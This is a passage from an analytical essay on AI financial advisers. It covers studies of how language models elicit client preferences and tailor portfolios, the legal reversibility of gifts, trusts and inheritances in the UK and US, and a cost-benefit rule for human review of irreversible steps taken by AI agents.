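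In the next stage, participants discussed four shares with the AI and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with an expert's, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Participants averaged 0.11 with an adviser that had no information about them, 0.48 with a personalised adviser that had captured more than half of their preferences, and −0.23 with a personalised adviser that had not. A failed interview therefore tended to steer people towards the wrong shares. Even so, participants rated the personalised and impersonal advisers similarly on almost every measure. They were also more willing to use an adviser with an extroverted manner than a conscientious one, although those who used the extroverted adviser ranked the shares less well.

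The model, Llama-3.1 8B, was small even at the time, and the human benchmark is based on one expert and nine conversations. A more basic limit is that the participants had the answers on a page in front of them. The experiment tests whether an AI can draw out facts that someone could state if asked, and whether it can cope with a confused client. It offers no evidence about what clients hide, leave unsaid or have not yet decided.

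People who seek advice on their own tend to volunteer little information. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI that knew nothing about them. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised some topics that users had left out, such as accessible savings, which came up in 84% of its replies but only 6% of the prompts. The model could reply only once, so it could not ask a question and use the answer. When the researchers replaced people's own words with a structured prompt containing fuller details, the model's advice on spreading spending over a lifetime improved.

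Asking a client about a changed answer can make a large difference to an AI's advice. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven current models the details of 200 real households and changed each household's latest risk answer so that it differed by one level from the previous one. When the models advised immediately, the recommended share of stocks moved by 33.5 percentage points on average. The researchers then had the adviser ask about the change first. If the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, the movement fell to 1.9 points, and if the client confirmed the change, the models followed it fully. A general warning that such answers are unreliable instead pushed recommendations for all clients towards a middling portfolio. In the main sample, the recommended share of stocks for clients who had refused all risk rose from 4% to 22%.

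This was close to a best case, since the researchers supplied the question and a clear scripted reply. The widow may well say she is not sure. A follow-up question can distinguish a slip from a change of mind, but it cannot establish a preference while she is still undecided.

Clarifying questions also affect how carefully people read the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a car. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before replying. Two of the three replies each person received broke a requirement in the instructions, such as a delivery deadline. People who had answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time checking the replies and more often accepted them unchanged, mistakes included. They were especially likely to accept a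 mistake in a part of the decision that a question had covered.

In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the stakes were low and nobody had a family to provide for, so the effect may be weaker in a meeting about a trust. If it carries over, a widow who has just told an AI about her son could read the clause governing his share less carefully than the rest of the deed. A sympathetic human adviser might have the same effect, but the researchers did not test this.

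### How well human advisers know their clients

Many advisers fall short of the one with whom software is usually compared, who has known the family for decades and understands it well. Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues found that finance professionals differed widely in how they understood clients' preferred levels of risk, so clients who had asked for different levels could end up with equally risky portfolios. In an online experiment reported in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?*, Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) asked professional and lay advisers to recommend portfolios for invented investors. Both groups responded sensibly to the investors' circumstances, but their own characteristics and portfolios also influenced their recommendations. The Canadian household research is consistent with these findings.

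These studies concern investment risk, which is among the easiest things to record on a form. An experienced adviser should have a greater advantage in understanding a family quarrel. But he may barely know the widow, having spent those decades talking mainly to her husband. He could misinterpret her silence, and because he never writes his interpretation down, nobody can correct it. When he retires, his successor starts with the same incomplete file that the software had.

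### From missing facts to a human decision

In general, a system works only with what someone has encoded, but a recording captures much that no one would enter on a form. Even so, better records will help only if the system uses them, and Ross and Lo found in *One Size Fits None* (2026) that models largely ignored the client details they were given.

The conclusion would not follow even if all the premises were true. An adviser who remembers the unpaid £40,000 can tell the system, which can then redraft the plan. She would be supplying facts, and someone or something else could still make the decision. Supporters of the argument need to explain why she cannot hand over what she knows at the start.

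The adviser probably does not know in advance which of her memories will matter. She has heard thousands of details about this family over 15 years, and the old loan seems trivial until a draft deed names the daughter as trustee of her brother's share. Someone who knows the family therefore needs to read the actual proposal before it takes effect and have the authority to stop it. If the adviser meets the widow alone, she may also notice that a relative is putting pressure on the widow, which could later become a ground for challenging a will.

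If the widow has not chosen between equality and protection, any plan that assumes one of them makes the choice for her. Both the system and a human adviser should leave the question open and ask her, because the decision is hers and her adviser's long experience gives him no right to make it.

The argument is therefore strongest for wills, trusts and large gifts, and weak for routine portfolio work. It also depends on the reviewer knowing the family. If human review were required, many firms would send the case to a head-office reviewer who has never met the family and sees the same file as the software. She may catch a drafting error, but she would not know about the loan, the gambling or the grandson's benefits.

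## Steps that cannot be undone

The third argument for keeping a person in charge is that some mistakes are hard to correct after they are made. If an AI agent buys the wrong fund, someone can notice a week later and sell it. If it transfers the widow's portfolio to trustees under the wrong deed, it may be too late to fix the mistake by then, so any check has to come before the transfer. On this argument, a person should approve every irreversible step in advance, meaning any step that cannot be undone, or can be undone only at great expense or with the consent of a court or tax authority. Eduardo Arista, one of the lawyers Burroughes interviewed, proposes a similar rule, under which a qualified adviser would review anything that creates a tax position, transfers wealth or modifies a structure before anyone carries it out.

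Arista's list is easy to apply, but it covers too much. Selling £200 of shares at a profit creates a tax position, and few clients would pay an adviser to approve it. A better rule would depend on how hard the step is to reverse and how much the client would lose.

### Degrees of reversibility

*The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, a paper on the timing of business investment, expresses reversibility as a single parameter. One number is not enough for a family, because reversing a decision may depend on other people's consent and a deadline as well as money.

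| Step | Way back | Deadline | Cost, or what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio trade | Make the opposite trade | None | Dealing costs, price movements and perhaps tax |
| Realised gain | In the UK, buy back the same shares, which largely cancels the gain; in the US, generally none | 30 days in the UK | Tax that falls due early, or that the family might never have paid |
| Completed gift | The recipient returns it or, in the US, disclaims it; a court sets it aside for a serious mistake | Nine months for a disclaimer; none fixed for a court claim, though delay can count against it | Legal costs; a voluntary return may count as a new gift |
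| Irrevocable trust | The trustee moves the assets to a new trust, the beneficiaries agree to a change, or a court intervenes | Usually none fixed | Legal fees and possible gift tax; the original owner seldom gets the assets back |
| Death | Heirs redirect their inheritance in the UK or disclaim it in the US | Two years in the UK, nine months in the US | The heirs who lose out must consent, and the dead person can no longer choose |

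The deadlines mean that a step can be reversible when the agent takes it but final a month later. Human review can therefore sometimes come after the step. A British firm could let an agent sell shares at once and have someone review the sale within 30 days. The review would matter to a 70-year-old with large untaxed gains, because death generally wipes out the tax on gains in both countries, and an unnecessary sale could create a tax bill her family would never have faced.

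### Changing an inheritance after a death

In the UK, people who inherit can redirect their inheritance by a deed of variation. If they do so within two years of the death, section 142 of the *Inheritance Tax Act 1984* treats the new arrangement as the dead person's own for inheritance tax. They must make the change in writing, state that they want this tax treatment and take no payment for it. They can do this even after the executors have distributed the estate. According to the government's guidance, *Change a will after a death*, a letter is enough, and the same method works where there was no will. Payne Hicks Beach's *Deeds of Variation* describes a matching election for capital gains tax.

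The main limit on changing an inheritance after a death is that everyone left worse off has to agree. Suppose the widow dies and leaves half her estate to her son outright. Even if her daughter is certain that a trust would protect his half from his gambling, only he can put it there. If the will leaves money outright to the disabled grandson, the family would probably need a court's approval to move it into a trust, because the change affects a child's interest, as Withers' *Your will, your legacy* warns.

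A client who cannot decide in her lifetime can plan to use these two years. Section 144 of the same Act applies to trusts that a will creates. If the widow leaves her estate on discretionary trusts, her trustees can wait to see how the son is doing. Tax law generally treats a distribution they make within the two years as though her will had provided for it.

The American remedy is narrower. Under the United States Code's section on *Disclaimers* (2021), a person may refuse a gift or inheritance in writing within nine months, or within nine months of turning 21 if that is later. Tax law then treats the property as never having passed to them. The refusal is irrevocable, and the person cannot choose who receives the property instead. An American daughter therefore could not redirect her share into a trust for her disabled son, as a British daughter could, because the will or state law would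 determine who receives it.

An heir can disclaim inherited property only if she has not accepted any benefit from it. If an AI agent sweeps the dividends from an inherited account into her current account, she may lose the right to disclaim it before anyone has asked whether she wants the money.

### Changing an irrevocable trust

An American trustee can sometimes replace a trust's outdated terms by decanting, which means moving its assets into a second trust with different terms. The Kansas Legislature (2023) describes decanting as an exercise of the trustee's discretion that doesn't require the beneficiaries' consent, and notes that trustees can abuse it to defeat the settlor's intentions. ArentFox Schiff's *Trust Modification Options* counts 42 states with decanting statutes, about half of them based on a uniform act. That act is stricter where the settlor gave the trustee only limited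 discretion. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado Uniform Trust Decanting Act* (2016) also bars decanting that would defeat a settlor's charitable or tax-related purpose. A couple who had put their company into a charitable remainder trust could therefore hardly use decanting to redirect the remainder to their children.

Beneficiaries can also agree to a change, but their agreement may create a tax bill. In a memorandum of December 2023, lawyers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered a trust whose creator personally paid the tax on its income. The trustee asked a state court to add a power to reimburse him, and his child consented, as state law required. The Tax Adviser's *Recent CCA raises concerns for irrevocable grantor trust modifications* explains that the IRS treated this consent as a gift from the child to the parent. Proskauer's *Modification of Grantor Trust to Include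 an Income Tax Reimbursement Provision* (2024) suggests that the reasoning may also apply to decanting. The memorandum is not a formal ruling, but the New York State Bar Association (2026) regards it as a preview of what the IRS would argue in court. A firm that assumes it can always correct a mistake by decanting may be underestimating the cost.

### *Pitt v Holt*

When other routes fail, a court may rescind (set aside) a gift or trust. The leading English case is *Pitt v Holt*, one of two appeals the UK Supreme Court decided in *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2013).

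Derek Pitt suffered severe head injuries in a road accident in 1990 and could no longer manage his affairs. The Court of Protection, which looks after the property of people in that position, appointed his wife Patricia as his receiver, a fiduciary role. His damages claim settled for £1.2 million. In 1994 she put the money into a discretionary trust, with the court's authority and on the advice of Frenkel Topping, a firm said to specialise in such settlements.

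Frenkel Topping's report covered income tax and capital gains tax but never mentioned inheritance tax. The trust incurred about £100,000 of it immediately and faced a further charge on its tenth anniversary. By 2010, the total with interest and any penalties had reached between £200,000 and £300,000. One more clause would have prevented the immediate charge by requiring that at least half of whatever the trustees applied during Mr Pitt's lifetime go to his benefit. The clause would probably not have changed how they used the money, because the trust existed to look after him.

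Mrs Pitt and her advisers learned of the tax in 2003. A negligence claim against Frenkel Topping followed in 2006 and eventually settled. After Mr Pitt died in 2007, Mrs Pitt and the other personal representative asked the High Court to set the trust aside on either of two grounds.

One ground was the rule in *Hastings-Bass*, which lets a court undo a decision that a trustee or other fiduciary made without considering something relevant. The High Court granted the claim on this ground, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal on this point. Lord Walker held that the rule requires a breach of duty, and Mrs Pitt had committed none because she had followed apparently competent advice. The trustees in the companion case, *Futter*, failed for the same reason. They had distributed money in the belief that the recipients' losses would cancel the taxable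 gains, but their solicitors had overlooked an amendment to the tax legislation.

Awkwardly, the remedy may be available if a trustee was careless, but not if she was careful and relied on advisers who were wrong. It is unclear whether a court would treat an AI tool as an apparently competent adviser for this purpose.

The other ground was mistake, which is open to anyone who makes a gift. The Court of Appeal had rejected it because Mrs Pitt understood the trust's legal effect and was wrong only about its tax consequences. The Supreme Court replaced that distinction with a broader test, under which the mistake must have caused the transfer and be so serious, judged objectively on the facts, that leaving it uncorrected would be unconscionable. Tax consequences can make a mistake more serious. Mrs Pitt had wrongly assumed that the trust had no adverse tax effects, and Parliament had intended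 the relief for just this kind of trust. In May 2013, the court set the trust aside, which cancelled the inheritance tax.

She was therefore able to undo the trust, but only on a second appeal, more than 18 years after creating it. The trust held just £6,259 when her husband died.

*Pitt v Holt* shows why an early check is valuable but is poor evidence that human approval provides one. The clause was still missing when Mrs Pitt signed, even though solicitors, a specialist firm, the Official Solicitor (who represented Mr Pitt) and the Court of Protection had all been involved. Lord Walker called the court's apparent lack of awareness one of the most remarkable features of the story. A program that ran through a list of taxes would probably have flagged the issue.

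Trusts and Estates' *The Scope of Pitt v Holt* reports an apparent increase in claims since the decision. But there are firm limits on when a court will set a transaction aside. Lord Walker suggested that courts might refuse to help people whose artificial tax avoidance goes wrong, and he distinguished a mistake from a wrong prediction. In a 1909 case, Lady Hood gave her elder daughter £8,600 to make her two daughters equal, forgetting that she had already given the elder daughter half of the fund. The court set the gift aside because she was wrong about an existing fact.

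Mr Griffiths, in his seventies, put shares worth over £2.6 million into a settlement. The gift would escape inheritance tax entirely if he lived another seven years, and he turned down insurance against dying sooner. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer eight months later, and he died the following spring. The judge set the gift aside only after finding, by a narrow margin, that Mr Griffiths already had cancer when he made it. Lord Walker doubted even that result, and said that without the finding the case would have been no different from failing to foresee a fatal road accident.

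A court might therefore help the widow if she signed wrongly believing she could take the portfolio back, but it would not do so merely because her children fell out three years later.

Ignorance alone does not amount to a mistake, although a court may infer that someone made a tacit assumption. If an AI agent transfers assets automatically while nobody is thinking about them, the court may find no human belief that could have been mistaken, unless the client's original instructions show one. A client who signs a short statement of the tax she expects to pay leaves evidence of what she believed. This is a modest reason for human sign-off, but it applies even when the person signing catches no errors.

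### The value of waiting

Courts will not correct a wrong prediction, so the best protection against one may be to wait until the facts are clearer. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this problem for the natural environment, where developers cannot easily restore what they destroy. The OECD credits them and Henry, also writing in 1974, with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

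Take an invented example. A family is considering a large gift that will save $1 million if they stay together, which has a 70% chance, and cost $2 million if they do not. If they wait a year and give only if they have held together, the saving falls to $0.8 million. The expected values are:

Give now: 0.7 × $1m − 0.3 × $2m = $0.1m

Wait, then decide: 0.7 × $0.8m = $0.56m

Giving now is worthwhile on average, but waiting is worth $0.46 million more. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning from the net value of postponing. If the family waited a year and then made the gift whatever happened, they would lose $0.04 million on average, assuming a break-up still cost $2 million. Delay is therefore valuable to them only if they learn something from it and act on it.

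Waiting is still better than giving now if the year reveals only about a quarter of the coming break-ups, provided there are no false alarms. But giving now becomes the better choice once the family's chance of staying together exceeds about 91%.

This reasoning supports delay and new information, but a human approver may provide neither. Software can hold a transfer for a year, ask the family about their circumstances and cancel the transfer if the answer is bad. An adviser who signs the same afternoon from the same file adds neither delay nor information. If she knows the family, she may add a great deal, but her knowledge of them is the second argument for keeping a person in charge, and the irreversibility of the gift only strengthens that argument.

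### When a review is worth its cost

Some steps cannot wait, and for others a year would reveal nothing. A firm then has to decide whether a check is worth paying for. A simple rule is to require sign-off when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability that the proposed step contains an error, d is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the loss that nobody could later recover, and c is the cost of the review. L should include the cost of any reversal. If an agent buys $100,000 of the wrong fund and the firm can sell it for a total cost of $500, L is $500.

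Suppose an AI's decision has a 2% chance of being wrong, a human reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each review costs $300. Reviewing a trade that could lose $500 saves $6 on average, so the firm loses $294 by reviewing it. Reviewing a transfer that could permanently lose $2 million saves $24,000 on average. At these rates, a review saves more than it costs when the possible loss is above $25,000.

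If better software cut the error rate from 2% to 0.1%, the break-even loss under this rule would rise to $500,000, and many reviews would no longer be worthwhile. Reviewing the $2 million transfer would still be worth $1,200, and it would pay for itself unless fewer than one such transfer in 4,000 contained an error. Firms can therefore expect to review fewer kinds of step as AI improves, while continuing to review those with the largest potential losses.

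The answer is just as sensitive to d. If the reviewer catches only 5% of errors, the break-even loss rises from $25,000 to $300,000.

The reviewer in the formula could also be a second program, which might catch 60% of errors for a dollar. If a person could then catch 60% of the remaining errors, her review of the $2 million transfer would still be worth $9,600. But if she mostly caught errors the program had already found, her review would add very little. The case for human review therefore depends on the person catching errors the software misses, such as a trust that is correctly drafted but wrong for the family.

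The formula treats a $2 million loss as 4,000 times as bad as a $500 loss. The larger loss is worse than that for a widow whose whole portfolio is at stake, which is a reason to review more than the formula calls for.

### Missed deadlines and small steps

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. If nobody signs a deed of variation within two years, the tax treatment is lost. If the widow dies without a valid will, her estate passes under the intestacy rules, and anyone left out depends on the goodwill of those who inherit. Requiring sign-off can make these outcomes more likely, because nothing happens while the approver is busy or on holiday.

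A high enough cost of delay justifies acting now. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that an investor should commit only when deferring would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. In the family's case, waiting gives up an expected $0.14 million of savings but avoids an expected $0.6 million of losses.

It may be hard to know in advance whether acting or waiting risks the greater loss. A textbook supplement from Carolina Academic Press gives the American exemption from gift and estate tax as $13.99 million for 2025 and says this high exemption was due to expire on 1 January 2026. Congress then kept it indefinitely. Families who had rushed to make gifts before the deadline could not take them back, but if Congress had done nothing, those who waited would have lost roughly half the exemption.

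The firm can account for delay in the review rule by including it in c. Suppose slow approval creates a 1% chance of missing a deadline worth $2 million. That adds $20,000 to the cost of the review and leaves little of its $24,000 benefit. The sensible response is to speed up approval. An agent can track the deadline, prepare the papers and call a second approver if the first does not reply, all of which are easy to reverse.

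The other objection is that many small acts can add up to a large irreversible one. Suppose an agent moves $24,000 into a trust every week. On the earlier figures, reviewing one transfer is worth $288, just under the cost of the review, so nobody reviews any of them. After 100 weeks, the agent has moved $2.4 million, and one review of the whole plan would have been worth $28,800. Firms therefore need limits on the running total for each client and recipient, as well as on each transaction, and a person should approve the plan before the first payment.

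Running totals require good records. *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, warns brokers that an agent may reach an apparently compliant result through improper intermediate steps. It advises them to define which actions an agent may take and when the agent must refer a matter to a person, and to log every step as well as the final output.

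A dollar limit on the agent's actions will still miss some important ones. For example, an heir who accepts a dividend of just $40 from inherited shares may lose her right to disclaim them. A firm has to identify the actions that cannot be undone and stop the agent from taking them without approval, however small the sum.

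## Suitability of advice

Selling an unsuitable portfolio does not recover what the client has already lost, and the loss may come just before she needs the money. A firm that wants software to recommend portfolios has to know which parts of the suitability assessment are calculation and how well current systems handle the rest. It also needs a fair comparison between those systems and human advisers.

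### What the rules ask about

Article 25 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services, sets the suitability test. Before a firm advises a client or manages her portfolio, it must find out her financial situation (including her ability to bear losses), her objectives (including her risk tolerance) and what she knows about the type of product. The recommendation must fit both her risk tolerance and her ability to bear losses. More detailed rules under the directive add her regular income, assets and commitments, and how long she wants to hold the investment. A firm that cannot get this information must not make a recommendation.

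Regulation Best Interest, the American rule for brokers, has a similar list: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs, risk tolerance and anything else the customer discloses. Capacity for loss has no separate entry and comes under financial situation and needs. The broker must have reason to believe that the product could suit at least some customers, that it serves this customer's best interest, and that a series of recommended trades is not excessive taken together. An AI agent that makes many small trades could breach the last requirement even if each trade is defensible on its own.

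| Item | What software can calculate or check | What someone has to weigh |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Whether the savings are likely to reach a stated sum | Which goal gives way if they cannot all fit |
| Horizon | Years until a known date | How firm the date is |
| Income | Income left after fixed spending | How secure the income is |
| Liquidity | Cash the client needs in the next few years | Which emergencies to allow for |
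| Knowledge | Past holdings and answers to test questions | Whether she understands this product or has merely owned it |
| Risk tolerance | A questionnaire score | Whether the score reflects a settled attitude |
| Capacity for loss | The largest fall that still leaves essential needs covered | What counts as essential |

Take a retired engineer of 63 who has $500,000 and describes himself as an "aggressive" investor. His pension covers his living costs, but in three years he plans to buy a flat in a retirement village for $400,000, so he can afford to lose $100,000. Suppose stocks might halve in value while bonds hold theirs. If *s* is the fraction of the portfolio in stocks, he needs

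$500,000 × (1 − 0.5*s*) ≥ $400,000

which means that *s* cannot exceed 40%. A portfolio with 80% in stocks would match his answer, but if stocks halved he would have $300,000 and could not buy the flat.

The European rule largely settles this conflict without human judgement. The recommendation has to fit both his tolerance and his capacity, so the lower limit applies. The problem is harder if he also wants $150,000 left over for care. If stocks return 5% a year on average and bonds 1%, he would need about 56% in stocks to reach $550,000 in three years, which is above his limit. No portfolio gives him everything he has asked for. He could buy the flat a year later, which would lower the required share to about 35%. He could also plan for less care, or accept some risk of losing the flat. A program can set out these choices and their consequences, but his profile doesn't show which he would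 mind least.

### One thousand invented clients

Even the easier half of the engineer's case requires an adviser to use the whole profile. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo tested whether language models do this. They created 1,000 client profiles that varied in age, income, savings, debt, dependants, education, marital status, investment experience, timeline and stated risk tolerance (four levels, from conservative to aggressive). They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads cases evenly over the range of each characteristic and keeps the characteristics almost unrelated. Older people are usually richer, so with real clients it can be hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to age or wealth. In this sample, the correlations between age, income and savings were all below 0.07.

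Each model received a client's profile and a menu of 20 products, ranging from savings accounts and government bonds to index funds and cryptocurrency. It had to divide the client's money among the products and give reasons. The four models, all from OpenAI, were the older GPT-4o and three sizes of GPT-5.4 (Nano, Mini and plain GPT-5.4).

Ross and Lo then fitted surrogate models, which are simpler statistical models that predict another system's output. Each surrogate predicted from the profile how much a language model would put into one class of asset. A surrogate that predicts well reveals which client facts the recommendations depend on. Ross and Lo expressed the importance of each fact as a weight *w*, with the weights adding up to 1, and measured feature concentration (FC) by adding the squares of the weights:

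FC = w₁² + w₂² + … + w_k²

With *k* facts, FC runs from 1/*k*, when they all count equally, to 1, when only one counts.

Suppose a surrogate uses only risk tolerance, horizon and income. If their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, FC is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, close to the minimum of 0.33. If the weights are 0.88, 0.07 and 0.05, FC is 0.774 + 0.005 + 0.003, or about 0.78, and nearly all of it comes from risk tolerance. GPT-4o's FC for stocks was 0.780, with 88% of the weight on risk tolerance. FC means little when a surrogate predicts badly, but this surrogate explained 88% of the variation in how much GPT-4o put into stocks, so its FC deserves some trust.

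The table gives the most important client fact for each model, and its weight, when the models worked without web search.

| Asset class | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Risk tolerance, 88% | Risk tolerance, 69% | Risk tolerance, 54% | Risk tolerance, 55% |
| Bonds | Risk tolerance, 74% | Risk tolerance, 58% | Risk tolerance, 39% | Risk tolerance, 52% |
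| Cash and savings | Risk tolerance, 82% | Risk tolerance, 37% | Risk tolerance, 23% | Liquid assets, 30% |
| Tax-advantaged accounts | Education goal, 84% | Education goal, 45% | Education goal, 70% | Education goal, 73% |

Ross and Lo say that risk tolerance accounts for 57–88% of the predictive weight across most models, but that range describes GPT-4o and, for stocks and bonds, GPT-5.4 Nano. The two larger GPT-5.4 models spread the weight more evenly across client characteristics, and the largest based its cash recommendations mainly on the client's liquid assets, as a good adviser might. Income still counted for very little.

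### When one fact should dominate

The bottom row of the table shows that high concentration is not always a fault. One of the tax-advantaged products was a 529 plan, an American account for education costs. A client who is not saving for anyone's education has little use for one, so that single fact should dominate.

There is even a respectable case for letting risk tolerance determine the holding of stocks. In Robert Merton's classic model of portfolio choice, the best fraction to hold is

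(expected return on stocks − safe return) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of stock returns)

and risk aversion is the only term that differs between clients. An adviser who applied this formula correctly would have an FC of 1. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles and concluded that the models could generally give suitable advice. According to Ross and Lo, they regarded the reliance on stated risk tolerance as broadly appropriate.

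But Merton's investor, unlike the engineer, has no flat to buy in three years, and his risk aversion is a known number rather than a box ticked on a form. Fieberg and colleagues used profiles that differed in risk preferences, home country, sustainability preferences, gender and investment experience. A test built on those differences can show that a model gives cautious people cautious portfolios, but it can hardly show what happens to a bold client who cannot afford a loss. The law requires advice to take account of a client's capacity for loss as well as their willingness to take risk, and on that point Ross and Lo's complaint still holds.

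### Web search

Ross and Lo also ran the test with web search. The models never searched when it was optional, so Ross and Lo required them to look up interest rates and market conditions. All four models then produced more diversified portfolios, although the improvement for the largest GPT-5.4 model was tiny.

With web search, the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios for different clients also became more alike. Ross and Lo measured the similarity between two clients' portfolios by adding up the smaller of the two holdings in each product and dividing by the sum of the larger holdings. If one client has 60% in stocks and 40% in bonds and another has the reverse, the similarity is 80 ÷ 120, or 0.67. Average similarity rose from 0.36 to 0.43 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.33 to 0.42 for Nano, but stayed at 0.26 for GPT-4o.

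Two language models from other developers judged GPT-5.4's explanations of its advice for 100 clients and mostly chose the versions written after a search as more specific and thorough. A reviewer who read only the explanations could therefore think the advice had become more personal, even though the portfolios had become more uniform.

Search made GPT-4o's cash recommendations much less concentrated, but the findings for its stock recommendations contradict each other. Ross and Lo report that concentration (FC) rose by 16% while the weight on risk tolerance fell from 88% to 81%. With a top weight of 81%, FC could be no higher than 0.69.

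The study has other limits. Its four models share a developer, and none of them could ask the client a question. The clients were evenly spread over the four levels of risk tolerance, and a fact that varies widely in the sample will tend to explain more of the advice. At a firm where almost everyone ticks "moderate", age and horizon would explain more. There is also no correct portfolio for any of these clients. Ross and Lo reply that whatever the correct portfolio is, it should not depend almost entirely on one answer, which seems right for stocks and bonds.

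### Later models and other developers

Bakshi and colleagues addressed two of these limits by using real households and seven recent models from five developers. For 800 households, they changed only the answer to the risk question, using two answers the same person had given two years apart. Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended stock holding moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most 4.2 points. Telling the models that they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest made little difference.

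A further test used 100 other households and every answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Moving from 0 to 10 raised the recommended stock holding by 48 to 72 percentage points. At 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to any household, whatever its age, wealth or horizon. At 10, the average recommendation was 85% for people under 40 and 55% for people aged 60 and over. Newer models' recommendations therefore depend partly on age, which bears on capacity, but far more on the stated answer.

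An adviser can estimate how much a changed answer should count. Let ρ be the correlation between people's first and second answers, and R² the proportion of the variation in answers that their other circumstances predict. Bakshi and colleagues use a standard result from the theory of measurement, which gives the fraction of a change that the adviser should treat as real:

λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

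If a client's answer goes up by one level, the adviser's estimate of her attitude should therefore go up by about a third of a level. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this standard allows. This result assumes, among other things, that the differences between the two answers are mostly noise, although the financial crisis must account for some of them. If the true reliability were 0.8, six of the models would still overshoot by 30 to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would roughly meet the standard. By another common formula, asking three comparable questions would raise the reliability from 0.47 to 0.73, although the researchers did not test this remedy.

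*One Advisor for the Whole World?* put the same portfolio problem to leading models in 21 countries, using each country's language. The advice hardly varied between countries, although the explanations mentioned local conditions. The models also failed to account for the household's balance sheet when the prompt stated it, which is further evidence that they are weak on capacity. Again, the explanations falsely suggested that the advice was tailored.

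The choice of model can affect the advice. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) compared older models and found that each had a different default risk profile. Llama tended to be cautious, while GPT was moderately aggressive and varied the most. A firm that changes its model supplier could therefore alter clients' portfolios even when their circumstances haven't changed. It should treat the change as a suitability decision and compare the old and new recommendations before switching.

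Some of the evidence is favourable. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated the effects of following GPT-5.2's advice throughout life. Most people would move closer to standard economic advice than they are now, with diversified funds, a cash reserve and fewer stocks after the age of 45. The main results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the later GPT-5.6 Terra. But the advice also had some serious faults. After a job loss, GPT-5.2's advice led to sharp cuts in spending even when the person had enough accessible savings to avoid them. It also recommended more stocks when an otherwise identical prompt labelled the client as a man, although a client's sex is no part of the suitability test.

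### How far human advisers tailor portfolios

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) is an early version of the Canadian research that Feng and colleagues cite. It uses records of more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. The later journal version covers 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients, according to Alpha Architect (2017). Advisers responded to clients' risk tolerance. The least tolerant clients held about 40% of their portfolios in risky assets, and the most tolerant held about 80%.

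Risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon, occupation and financial knowledge together explained only 13% of the variation in the risky share of clients' portfolios. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 32%. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile for risk to one at the 75th raised the risky share of a client's portfolio by 20 percentage points.

Clients who are comfortable with risk may choose advisers who are too, so Foerster and colleagues followed clients who changed advisers. This allowed them to control for each client's lasting traits, including those missing from the records. Accounting for the adviser still raised the explained variation in portfolio risk from 30% to 45%. Where the data included an adviser's own portfolio, that portfolio was by far the strongest predictor of the risk in clients' portfolios. Self-employed clients held slightly more in stocks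 than other people, even though their incomes tend to be less secure, so human advisers seem to have handled capacity for loss poorly too.

The gap between this 13% and the 88% that the surrogate explained for GPT-4o does not show that software tailors its advice nearly seven times as well. Real portfolios include old purchases and assets that clients have refused to sell, while the surrogate had every client fact that the language model used.

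Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, compared Gemini and ChatGPT with 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe. The advisers chose one of seven portfolios for each of ten invented wealthy clients. On a scale where 7 is the riskiest, they averaged 3.68. Gemini averaged 1.15 points lower when it had only the client's details, and ChatGPT 0.19 lower. Advisers who held more stocks themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. Gemini showed a similar bias when the prompt described a human adviser's characteristics and holdings, and the bias almost disappeared without that description. A firm that tells a model to imitate its best adviser may therefore also reproduce that adviser's personal investment preferences.

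A later version of the study covered nine models. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most set-ups grouped clients in cautious portfolios and responded less than the advisers did to differences between clients, though one version of GPT-5.2 came close to the human pattern. On the study's assumptions, £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious AI. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the human figure to £190,300. These projections do not show that the cautious portfolios were wrong for these clients.

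Other evidence on responsiveness points the opposite way. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rumpf and others in which a language model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' advice did. One possible explanation is that the adviser or model in the private-banking study had to infer each client's attitude from a description, and models may respond strongly to an explicit answer but weakly to a description. Neither study tests this directly, but it would matter to a firm deciding whether to give a model a form or meeting notes.

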